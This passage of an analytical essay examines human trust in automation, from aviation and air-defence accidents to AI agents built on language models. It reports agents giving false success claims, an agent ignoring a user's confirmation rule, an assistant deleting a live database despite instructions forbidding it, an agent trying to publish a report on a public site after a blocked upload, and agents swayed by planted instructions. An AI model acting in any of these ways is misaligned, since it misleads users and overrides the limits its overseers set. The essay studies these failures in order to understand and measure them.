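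The argument is strong for a ship under missile attack, where waiting can kill the crew, but weaker for a vehicle beside a road, where the usual risk of waiting is that the vehicle gets away. In real accidents, people in a hurry have made mistakes both by ignoring a machine and by obeying it.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had an automatic collision warning system. *In Automation We Trust?*, by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, describes how the system told the passenger jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend. But an air traffic controller, who did not know the cargo plane was descending, told the passenger jet to descend. The jet's crew followed the controller, the cargo crew followed the warning system, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

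According to the German investigators' 2004 report, the controller ordered the crew to descend about seven seconds before the warning system's instruction to climb. The crew had already started down by then, and they had about half a minute to resolve the contradiction. The investigators found that the rules for handling a conflict between a controller and the warning system were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew were not simply careless about the system.

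In the Patriot cases, crews acted on wrong classifications by the system. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. Its crew fired and killed both men on board the jet. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

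A rule to follow the machine when time is short would have saved the people over Überlingen and those on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, but the Patriot crews were following such a rule. The machines had different tasks. The collision warning system had to locate the other aircraft and choose between up and down, and the two aircraft's systems exchanged signals so that they would not choose the same direction. The Patriot had to identify an aircraft from how it flew and from its failure to answer an electronic challenge, but a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment would also fail to answer. International rules now direct pilots to follow the warning system over a controller. A similar rule for target recognition would need far stronger evidence that the software is right.

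Accidents show that trained crews can make both kinds of mistake, which the experiments with students and online volunteers can't show. But we can't tell from accidents how often either kind happens, because nobody investigates the many times when a hurried crew followed a machine and was right.

### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known experiment on trust in an emergency seems to show that frightened people will follow almost any machine. In 2016, Robinette and colleagues staged an evacuation in a real building. A robot first led each participant to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor, an alarm sounded, and the robot pointed towards an exit they had not used. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had seen it fail a few minutes earlier. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit,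 and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

The result conflicts with the usual finding that failures reduce reliance. But the experiment had no group that faced the same choice without an alarm, so it can't separate the effect of urgency from that of having a robot to follow. The robot carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, which participants could reasonably take as an assurance from the people who ran the building. Some may also have guessed that the fire was not real. Following the robot was not obviously foolish, because a robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting room may still be able to lead people to an exit.

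Unlike someone in a smoky corridor, a pilot has trained for emergencies and knows the machine. The experiment gives reason to doubt that a machine's bad record will stop people from following its advice when they are alarmed and have no plan of their own.

### Deciding before the emergency

Pilots seem unwilling to work out how far to trust a machine during an emergency. Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, interviewed two German airline pilots and a former fighter pilot who tests passenger aircraft. The pilots saw two mock-ups of a tool for choosing another airport when a passenger has a heart attack. One flagged problems with each airport, such as bad weather, and the other ranked the airports.

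The researchers asked what the pilots would do if the tool might have missed something. One said he wouldn't use it in that case: "Then it occupies me more than taking the decision myself." Another said that a tool with so much influence on their decisions had to recognise such problems reliably. All three made reliability a condition of using the tool.

Pearson and colleagues found that busier people trusted an automated map less, and suggest that judging the map took more effort than it seemed to be worth. If so, designers can't count on a busy pilot to read a confidence score, recall how the software performs in dust and adjust her trust accordingly. She is more likely to use or ignore the tool without assessing how reliable it is.

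The interviews covered only three pilots, none of whom had flown with the tool, so they can't show how pilots in general would behave. The demand is also impossible to meet in full, because nobody can guarantee that software will recognise every launcher. The airline pilots said they never trust anything blindly and always check. These statements are compatible if the checks they had in mind were quick, such as comparing the tool's weather report with a source they already know.

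The pilots prepare for time pressure by looking for possible landing places throughout a flight, so much of the decision is already made when something goes wrong. One pilot said of a real diversion, "we just executed our plan". A fighter pilot could likewise decide before take-off where she will accept the jet's target recognition, where she will insist on a second look and where she will refuse to strike.

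She would need experience with the jet's target proposals to draw those lines well. One of the airline pilots had diverted only four or five times in twelve years, and he doubted that pilots would turn to a tool they never used on ordinary days. A fighter pilot uses her jet's autonomous flying on every sortie, but unless she also sees its target proposals in training, she could first see one when she has 20 seconds to answer.

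## Which designs and kinds of training improve shared decisions?

If a pilot has 20 seconds to answer a proposal, most of what could help her has to happen earlier, in the design of the jet and in training. Researchers often report that a remedy raised trust, which doesn't show that it improved decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw an AI's answer and then an explanation. They were right 49.8 percent of the time after the answer and 48.8 percent after the explanation, although they had become more confident. A useful remedy helps people choose better, or equally well in less time. (The attention system that Smith and Schnell tested in flight did better than this, because task performance rose along with trust.)

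### Motion that reveals intent

The way a jet moves can show a pilot what it is about to do. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties of motion that can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it.

If the pilot has sent the jet to the eastern of two neighbouring valleys, she expects it to fly straight there. But if the jet's software chose that valley, a straight path may not show her the choice until the jet is nearly there. Swinging wide to the east at the start would take longer but let her see the choice sooner.

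The researchers' model assumes that people expect efficient movement. An observer considers how much effort the path so far would waste under each possible goal, and updates her odds by the rule

odds of east after = odds of east before × *e*^(effort wasted if west − effort wasted if east).

As an invented example, suppose she starts with even odds between east and west. A straight path wastes nothing if the goal is east and 0.5 units if it is west, so seeing it makes her 62 percent sure of east. A wide swing wastes 0.3 units if the goal is east and 2.3 if it is west, so seeing it makes her 88 percent sure of east.

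In 2015, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested this with 18 people and a real robot in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person gathered the tea ingredients for that colour. When two cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33 percent sooner with legible motion than with merely predictable motion. They didn't finish the whole task significantly faster, partly because some looked back at the robot to check. They also didn't trust the legible robot significantly more, so measuring only trust would have missed the benefit.

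Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggerating a robot's motion beyond a certain point confused people and made them less sure of the robot's goal.

Legible flying could help the pilot keep clear of the jet and see which vehicle it is approaching. It can't show her whether the vehicle is a launcher. People on the ground may also be able to work out what the jet is going to do.

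### Showing the machine's reasons

To judge the proposal itself, the pilot needs to know what the software took into account. Many displays that show this follow a model by Chen and colleagues called situation awareness-based agent transparency, which has three levels. The first covers the system's goals, the second adds its reasons, and the third adds its predictions. In the jet, the display might show that the software is searching for launchers, that it has detected a tube on the vehicle's bed, and that the vehicle will reach a tunnel in 20 seconds.

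Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested displays based on this model. In each of 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles after software recommended one. The recommendation was right 75 percent of the time. In half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the software gave to speed, fuel and concealment. In the other half, it also showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had allowed for. If the software had not allowed for rain when it should have, the chart had no rain symbol, so an attentive student could spot the mistake.

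Some of the students received no information about the software's confidence. With the fuller display, they accepted 91 percent of the right recommendations, up from 85 percent, and rejected 73 percent of the wrong ones, up from 72 percent. Their overall accuracy therefore rose by almost 5 percentage points, and they reached correct decisions about a second faster.

This is an improvement, but it would not help a pilot whose main fear is a wrongful strike, because she would approve strikes on more of the real launchers and about as many of the crane lorries. The students also trusted the software more with the fuller display, although they were no better protected against its mistakes.

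The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes other experiments with better results, in which more transparent systems led people to accept more correct proposals and reject more wrong ones. Transparency can help people catch errors, but designers have to test whether a particular display does so.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score should help the pilot decide when to check a recommendation more carefully. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by showing 67 of their students a confidence label with each recommendation. The software was right 90 percent of the time when the label was "highly confident" and 60 percent when it was "somewhat confident".

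The labels were accurate, but they didn't improve decisions overall. Students accepted more of the right recommendations when the label was "highly confident" (91 percent) than when it was "somewhat confident" (87 percent), but they rejected fewer of the wrong ones (64 percent versus 74 percent).

A simple rule might have worked better than their judgement. In practice missions without any advice, these students had chosen correctly 82 percent of the time. The two labels were equally common, so if the students had accepted every "highly confident" recommendation and otherwise chosen for themselves, they could have expected to be right in about

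(90 + 82) / 2 = 86 percent of missions.

They managed about 83 percent with the simpler display. With the fuller one, they did about as well as the rule.

Experienced pilots can also misuse a good confidence score. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on handling ice in flight. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many who saw it rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of that advice was right. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) similarly found that showing people an AI's confidence made them follow bad advice less often but reject good advice more often, and their performance did not improve.

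All these problems arose with informative confidence scores. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) examined what happens when the scores are too high. In its first experiment, people's accuracy improved by about 4.7 percentage points less with an overconfident AI than with one whose confidence matched its accuracy, mainly because they followed more wrong advice. A second experiment found a loss of about 4.5 points, linked instead to rejecting good advice.

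The jet's confidence score could be right on average and still cause this harm. If the software is less accurate near towns and the score doesn't reflect that, the pilot will see scores that are too high where a mistake is most likely to kill bystanders.

### Helping a pilot think ahead

These displays all start from the machine's answer, and the person works backwards to check it. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested an alternative that helps pilots reason forwards from the situation. They asked 32 airline pilots to choose where to divert in three simulated emergencies, using one of four versions of a planning tool.

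Every version had a map and a table of nearby airports. One version added recommendations once an emergency had begun. Another made no recommendations but highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a strong crosswind, throughout the flight so that pilots could prepare. A third combined the two. The fourth had only the map and table, and pilots could open it only in an emergency.

In the third emergency, a power cut had closed Hamburg airport, and the tool recommended landing at Hanover. The tool had no information about traffic, so it could not take into account that other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill it up. The table shows how many pilots chose Hanover without considering those flights.

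| Version of the tool | Pilots who fell into the trap |
|---|---|
| Map and table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations did significantly worse than those with no AI. The evidence for hints is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared each AI version with the plain one, but the claim that thinking ahead protects pilots from bad recommendations depends on the difference between 6 and 3. By the same statistical test, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 16 percent of the time.

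The hints also misled some pilots. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, which was a good airport to choose. Many pilots thought the wet runways were harmless but found the red hard to ignore.

The trap shows what happens when a recommendation is bad, but not how often recommendations would be bad in service. In the first emergency, an engine failure, the recommendation was sound. Pilots using the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with the plain table, and nearly everyone chose the recommended airport.

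An Australian experiment supports keeping recommendations. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students choose between uncrewed vehicles with and without recommendations from software. The recommendations were right 82.5 percent of the time. The students were right 85 percent of the time without them and 89 percent with them, so the students and software together did better than either alone. Extra information about the software's calculations improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it.

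One possible reason for the different results is that the students had everything they needed on the screen, while the airline pilots had to think of something the tool left out. If so, recommendations are most dangerous when the system lacks an important fact, such as the radio call about the friendly patrol.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, 30 of 32 pilots said the tool's greatest value was that it put a lot of information in one place. Stanford engineers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested an assistant with a similar purpose in flight. It runs on an iPad and searches checklists and manuals when, for example, a warning light comes on (Beach, *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*). Twenty-four pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, one with the assistant and one without. The team wanted to measure the assistant's effect on workload, decisions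 and how well pilots diagnosed obscure faults.

In January 2026, the researchers were still analysing the results, so the trial can't yet count as evidence that the assistant improves decisions. An assistant that finds the relevant page in seconds leaves the pilot more time to think, but it could also lead her to the wrong checklist faster.

### Answering before seeing advice

Designers can also hold back the machine's answer until the person has thought about the problem. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and replace it. One version showed the AI's suggestion only after people had given their own answer, another showed it after a 30-second wait, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The AI identified the right ingredient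 in 75 percent of the pictures.

The results for the three versions did not differ significantly, so the last column of the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Holding the suggestion back reduced the harm from bad advice but did not remove it, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the figures, people did about 5 percentage points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. A commander who fears wrongful strikes more than missed launchers might still accept that trade-off.

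People tended to give the lowest ratings to the versions that protected them most. Those who trusted the AI more also did worse when it was wrong. If a manufacturer chose between these designs by asking users which they trusted, it could easily pick the more dangerous one.

The time needed depends on the version. A 30-second wait is useless to a pilot who has 20 seconds to decide. Requiring her own answer first is more practical, and in the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, hurried people who answered first accepted bad advice less often. But forming that answer also takes time. The trained aircrew in the French experiment took 6 seconds to judge a proposal. If answering first adds 5 seconds, four jets that each send a proposal every 90 seconds will take up 49 percent of her time instead of 27 percent. If each sends one every 30 seconds, judging them all would take 147 percent of her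 time.

A partial solution is to direct her attention without giving the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool by Lindvall and colleagues that shows pathologists the suspicious parts of an image without revealing how it classified them. The jet could similarly mark a vehicle on her display, send the picture and withhold its classification until she has given hers. She would still know that the software had flagged the vehicle, so her view wouldn't be fully independent.

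Airline crews already do something like this. One pilot in the diversion study said that a captain should avoid naming a preferred airport first, so that the first officer can form a separate opinion.

### Deciding in advance

A pilot can save time by deciding before take-off which choices to leave to the jet. Auto-GCAS already works this way. It takes over only when a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted. A rule for target proposals would have to specify which choice it covers, under what conditions the pilot will accept the software's answer, and what happens if those conditions don't hold or she can't tell whether they do.

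Such a rule can improve accuracy as well as save time. The software in the earlier example is right nine times in ten over desert and six times in ten near a town. Suppose a pilot is right eight times in ten in both places and flies in each equally often. She will be right 75 percent of the time if she always accepts the software's answer and 80 percent if she always uses her own. If she accepts the software's answer over desert and decides for herself near a town, she will be right 85 percent of the time. She can apply this rule in a hurry because it depends only on where she is.

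The evidence that such preparation helps is indirect. In the second emergency that Zhang and colleagues staged, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. At least 8 of the 16 pilots with continuous hints used a plan they had made earlier in the flight, such as which airport to choose if something urgent happened. Pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Zhang and colleagues think these pilots were faster because the recommendation confirmed a plan they already had.

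The other emergencies showed the limits of planning. When Hamburg closed, most of the preparation was useless because pilots had planned for an urgent landing and now had plenty of time. After the engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reassess their options. A fighter pilot's rules could similarly go out of date if the front line moved or an update changed the recognition software.

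Refusing in advance is safer than approving in advance. If the pilot decides never to approve a strike near a town without a second look, the main risk is that a launcher escapes. If she decides to approve every high-scoring target over the desert, she may kill people no one expected to be there when the rule was made. The balance changes when waiting is itself deadly, as it was for the destroyer in Montgomery's story.

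### Training together

To write good rules, a pilot needs to know how the jet's software behaves. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, argued in July 2026 that simulations and exercises are the next step towards trust between operators and collaborative combat aircraft. He said people "have to accumulate a basis for trust over time" (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

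Simulators have an advantage over ordinary flying because trainers can show a pilot a hundred roadside vehicles in an afternoon and tell her what each one was. They can also replay a mission to show her what the machine was doing while she made her choices. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) describes such a review for people who supervise ground robots. The review displays the road, the obstacles and the robot's autonomous behaviour in colour, alongside the person's steering.

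Kendall's argument is plausible, but controlled experiments support only part of it. In the French experiment, 45 minutes of practice with feedback roughly halved the aircrew's errors. They practised checking sentences against pictures, so the result shows that people can learn to check a proposal faster and better, but not that they can learn when a particular machine is likely to be wrong, which may be harder. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students learned after every mission whether the recommendation had been right, and over 200 missions they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong ones.

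Training can also lead people to trust a system too much if everything goes well. Trainers may remove failures from an exercise to keep it on schedule, or manufacturers may choose scenarios that their software handles. If a pilot sees 50 proposals and all are right, the counting rule used earlier gives an expected success rate of 51/52, or 98 percent. If the software is actually right 90 percent of the time, she will expect about one mistake in the next 50 proposals and get about five. She will also have had no practice at rejecting a wrong one. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* had probably learned to use his equipment in a similar way.

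Even an honest exercise may happen to include no failures. If the software is wrong 2 percent of the time, a pilot who sees 20 proposals has a 67 percent chance of seeing no mistakes. Trainers therefore have to insert some mistakes on purpose.

Inserted failures can distort the pilot's expectations in the other direction. Half of the sentences in the French experiment were false. That proportion is good for practising telling true from false, but the same failure rate in training would make a fairly reliable jet seem much less reliable than it is. Trainers can reduce this by telling the pilot how often the software is wrong in service and using the inserted failures to teach her what its mistakes look like.

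## Can people trust the judgement of AI agents built on language models?

A trainer can tell a pilot how often the jet's software is wrong only if the software has a fairly stable error rate, but AI agents built on language models often don't have one. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. An agent connects the model to tools so it can run code, send messages or change files without a person carrying out each step.

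### Why an agent is harder to judge than a pump

An operator in Muir's milk plant watched one pump do one job. An agent's user may ask it to fix a program and then rebook a flight, so her trust needs to be much more specific than the operator's. An average score is little help in deciding which tasks to trust an agent with. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 changes that experienced engineers wanted made to real software. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 67.3 and 63.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. However, their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 of the tasks, and each model did better on some of these.

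The same agent can also get different results from the same request. Opus 5.5 fully completed 47 of the 100 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 9 of them every time. GPT-6 Astra completed fewer tasks at least once (36) but more of them every time (15). A user who sees Opus 5.5 succeed once therefore has less reason to expect a repeat than the pump's operator had. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that current models find hard, so results may well vary less in ordinary work. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions, and results varied on 18 to 46 percent of them, depending on the model.

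Developers also replace the models often. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, it compared the new model with a version from June and warned that scores in its older reports weren't directly comparable. As with the X-62A's changing software, a user can't tell how much of her experience with the old version still applies to the new one.

Finally, an agent can give a confident account of what it did and why, whereas a pump could only display a flow. In the skin-diagnosis experiment, such explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Users who assume that a fluent explanation is sound will think they understand the agent's judgement, even though they have only read a plausible description of it.

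### Four parts of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used ideas from aviation and nuclear safety to measure what a single accuracy score leaves out. The final version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The February draft covered 14, according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*.

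The models attempted 165 research problems from the GAIA benchmark that required browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The researchers tested four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Run each task five times and compare results, actions and costs |
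| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Rephrase the instructions, make tools fail, change data formats |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Have a language model check the record for violations |

The four dimensions contain twelve metrics. The one for consistent results gives each task a score of

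(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Suppose a customer who is entitled to a refund asks for it five times, and the agent approves it three times. Then *p* is 0.6 and the score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. If the agent approves the refund all five times, the score is 1. If it refuses all five times, the score is also 1, since a consistent agent need not be a reliable one.

The metric is useful because it distinguishes between agents with the same accuracy. A user can learn which tasks to keep for herself if an agent always succeeds at the same 60 percent of them, but not if it succeeds at every task 60 percent of the time. Five runs give only a rough measure, though. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly.

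According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, the February draft calculated this metric incorrectly. The formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so the draft's consistency scores were too low.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would still have a good average. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the research problems.

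Newer models' stated confidence came closer to their real success rates, and they broke fewer rules. But some of the newest got worse at judging which research problems they had solved. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to do a task.

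Whether reliability improved only a little depends partly on the scale. Across the 15 models on the Princeton site, reliability and accuracy rise together, with a correlation of about 0.92. Reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, which looks narrow beside the accuracy range of 16.7 to 80.0 percent.

Part of that link comes from how the researchers score predictability. They subtract from 1 the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and its result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that is always 90 percent confident would score 0.35 if it were right 20 percent of the time and 0.83 if it were right 80 percent of the time. Its score would more than double even though its confidence would still be the same whether it succeeded or failed. Some of the measured gain in reliability may therefore reflect higher accuracy, which strengthens the case for measuring consistency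 separately.

The site has no results for models newer than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The programming results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra show that inconsistency was still common in October 2026, but the two sets of tasks are too different to show whether it had declined.

These metrics are mainly evidence for trust in behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues themselves point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't want.

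### When other people and tools get in the way

Most tests place an agent in a world that contains only what the task needs. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added everyday hazards to 618 tasks in simulated apps, such as email and payment services. In one task, a user asks the agent to change a password to one he has picked, but a friend emails to suggest another. Other hazards were stray instructions in a record, invitations to change something in an unrelated app, and an error message that left it unclear whether an action had gone through.

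Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5 percent without hazards to 31.3 percent with all of them. Claude Fable 5.1's pass rate fell from 96.6 to 56.0 percent. For the stronger models, the most damaging hazard was a request from someone other than the user, as in the password example. An agent needs judgement to decide whose instructions to follow, and a 96.6 percent pass rate when only one person gives instructions is poor evidence that it has that judgement.

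Repeated attempts helped little. Of the 13 models that attempted the tasks four times, 12 did worse on their best attempt with hazards than on a single attempt without them. The combined figure is too pessimistic a forecast of ordinary use, since few errands involve every hazard at once.

The agents' reports also became less trustworthy when there were hazards. The share of runs that included a false claim, such as reporting success on an unfinished task, rose from 27.4 percent without hazards to 61.4 percent with them. Lia and Dipta didn't test whether people believed these reports, but a user who checks only the agent's summary is more likely to read a false one when something has interfered with the work.

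### What experienced users stop checking

Coding agents provide the best evidence on how oversight changes with experience, because millions of people use them and the software records what they approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asked users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

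Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users who have turned approvals off can stop the agent only by interrupting it, whereas those who approve each action can refuse one. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users were paying less attention. Users supplied missing context or a correction in only 32 percent of interruptions, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also measure reliance rather than trust. Some users may have taken a while to change an annoying default, and those who distrusted the agent may have left before their 750th session.

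Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed. Users may examine plans more closely because a plan shows more of the agent's judgement. A plan also gives them more to disagree with, and most of the actions were probably harmless.

The company tested whether people would notice a harmful action, because an approval rate alone doesn't measure this. While each of 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, the company replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with the research on complacency.

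An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding human approval would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6 percent. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16.

These results are good evidence that frequent approval requests are a weak safeguard, but weaker evidence about how carefully people protect their own work, because the testers worked in a practice environment where nothing of theirs was at risk. Anthropic used the results to justify making the automated check the default, but the 89 percent figure doesn't show how often the check blocks harmless commands.

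Many users seem to prefer checking larger pieces of work. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, and 11 wanted the agent to check in at important milestones. *SWE-chat* (2026) classified real coding sessions and found that the most common type of user corrected the agent's output meticulously. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20 percent of developers logged or audited what their agents did as they worked. Checking the finished code can catch a bug, but it comes too late for some actions. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

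### Correct work without permission

People can lose trust in an agent that disobeys an instruction, even when its work is right. For *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), 30 people read scripted stories about agents that start useful work before anyone asks. In one story, a language student tells an agent always to get her confirmation before adding a review session to her calendar. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a suitable session in a free slot and tells her afterwards.

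Although the session causes no problems, readers' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent went from respecting such a preference to ignoring it, and rose by only 1.27 points after the opposite change. In stories where the agent respected the preference, ignored it and then respected it again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though readers thought the agent's last action was appropriate.

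The loss of trust is reasonable. The good calendar entry is evidence of the agent's ability, but the agent added it without asking, which shows that it may not keep to a limit the user has set. That matters for tasks where a mistake would be serious. In Mayer's terms, the action counts against the agent's integrity but not its ability. The size of the effect is less certain, because the participants only read about the agents, and each story drew attention to the broken instruction.

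An agent can also lose a user's goodwill by offering correct help at a bad time. Participants accepted correct help in only 27 percent of cases when it competed with what they were doing, but accepted help prepared overnight in 98 percent, even though it needed correcting in the morning.

Oh and colleagues also ran real models with simulated users. Claude Opus 5 did the best work, but its choices about how far to go without asking matched the user's preference only 52 percent of the time. Language models acting as judges still gave it 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for competence. Their overall trust ratings mostly followed the quality of the work, so a developer who relied on such judges could miss the behaviour that made readers lose trust in the agents in the stories.

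### Do published values tell users why a model acts?

Roff and Danks argued that soldiers can't trust a machine's judgement without knowing why it acts. Some developers now partly address this by publishing documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, that describe how they want their models to behave and what should take priority when instructions conflict.

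One reason to publish the documents that describe how a model should behave is that users need something to reason from. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* argues for a clear public framework as AI becomes more capable and widely used. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. A user who knows this has some reason to expect the agent to ask before it deletes her only copy of a file, even if she has never seen it face that choice. She can also use the constitution to decide what to test, for example by setting up a harmless deletion and seeing whether the agent asks first.

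Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* contrasts OpenAI's long list of rules with Anthropic's 84-page description of Claude's character. It argues that people need agents with integrity because no rulebook can foresee every situation, which is close to the case for trust in judgement. However, outsiders can check whether an agent follows a rule more easily than they can check its character.

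OpenAI tested how closely its models follow its Model Spec and found compliance of 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). *SpecEval* (2025) scored older models against their own developers' documents and gave Anthropic 0.82, OpenAI 0.76 and Google 0.64, but each developer's model also acted as the judge.

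Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, ran a harsher test. They turned each rule into four prompts, from a direct request to one that pressed the model to break the rule. GPT-4o failed 70.7 percent of the Model Spec's hard constraints, while two Claude models failed 0.0 and 9.1 percent of those in their constitution. The GPT-4o result doesn't contradict OpenAI's 72 percent, because the two tests used different rules and prompts. Rhodes and Singer also had other language models judge the same answers. The ranking of the tested models stayed the same, but one model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the judge.

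They also tested models on other developers' documents. After allowing for some documents being harder to follow, they couldn't show that models followed their own developer's document any better. Models may behave well for reasons largely unrelated to the document, such as the general politeness and caution that most developers train into them. If so, a user who explains Claude's behaviour by quoting its constitution could predict that behaviour correctly while misunderstanding its cause.

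Even if a model has learned a stated value, that value doesn't fully determine how it will behave. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) objected to an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution because it left the model to decide how to balance competing principles. Suppose an agent looking after a company's computers at night sees what looks like an intruder copying customer records, and nobody answers its messages. Shutting everything down would be drastic, but the leak would be irreversible. An instruction to avoid both drastic actions and irreversible harm gives the company's staff little idea what the agent will do.

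People's stated values have the same gap, but a pilot has usually seen her wingman make some hard choices. An agent's user has to look at cases in which its stated values conflict. Developers sometimes supply such cases. Anthropic describes one in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated check blocked it.

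Chan wants developers to report how closely their models follow the documents and how they ensure this. An overall percentage would be of limited use to someone deciding whether to let an agent work unattended. If the agent follows 89 percent of the rules, they still need to know which ones it breaks and whether the developer has changed the model since the test.
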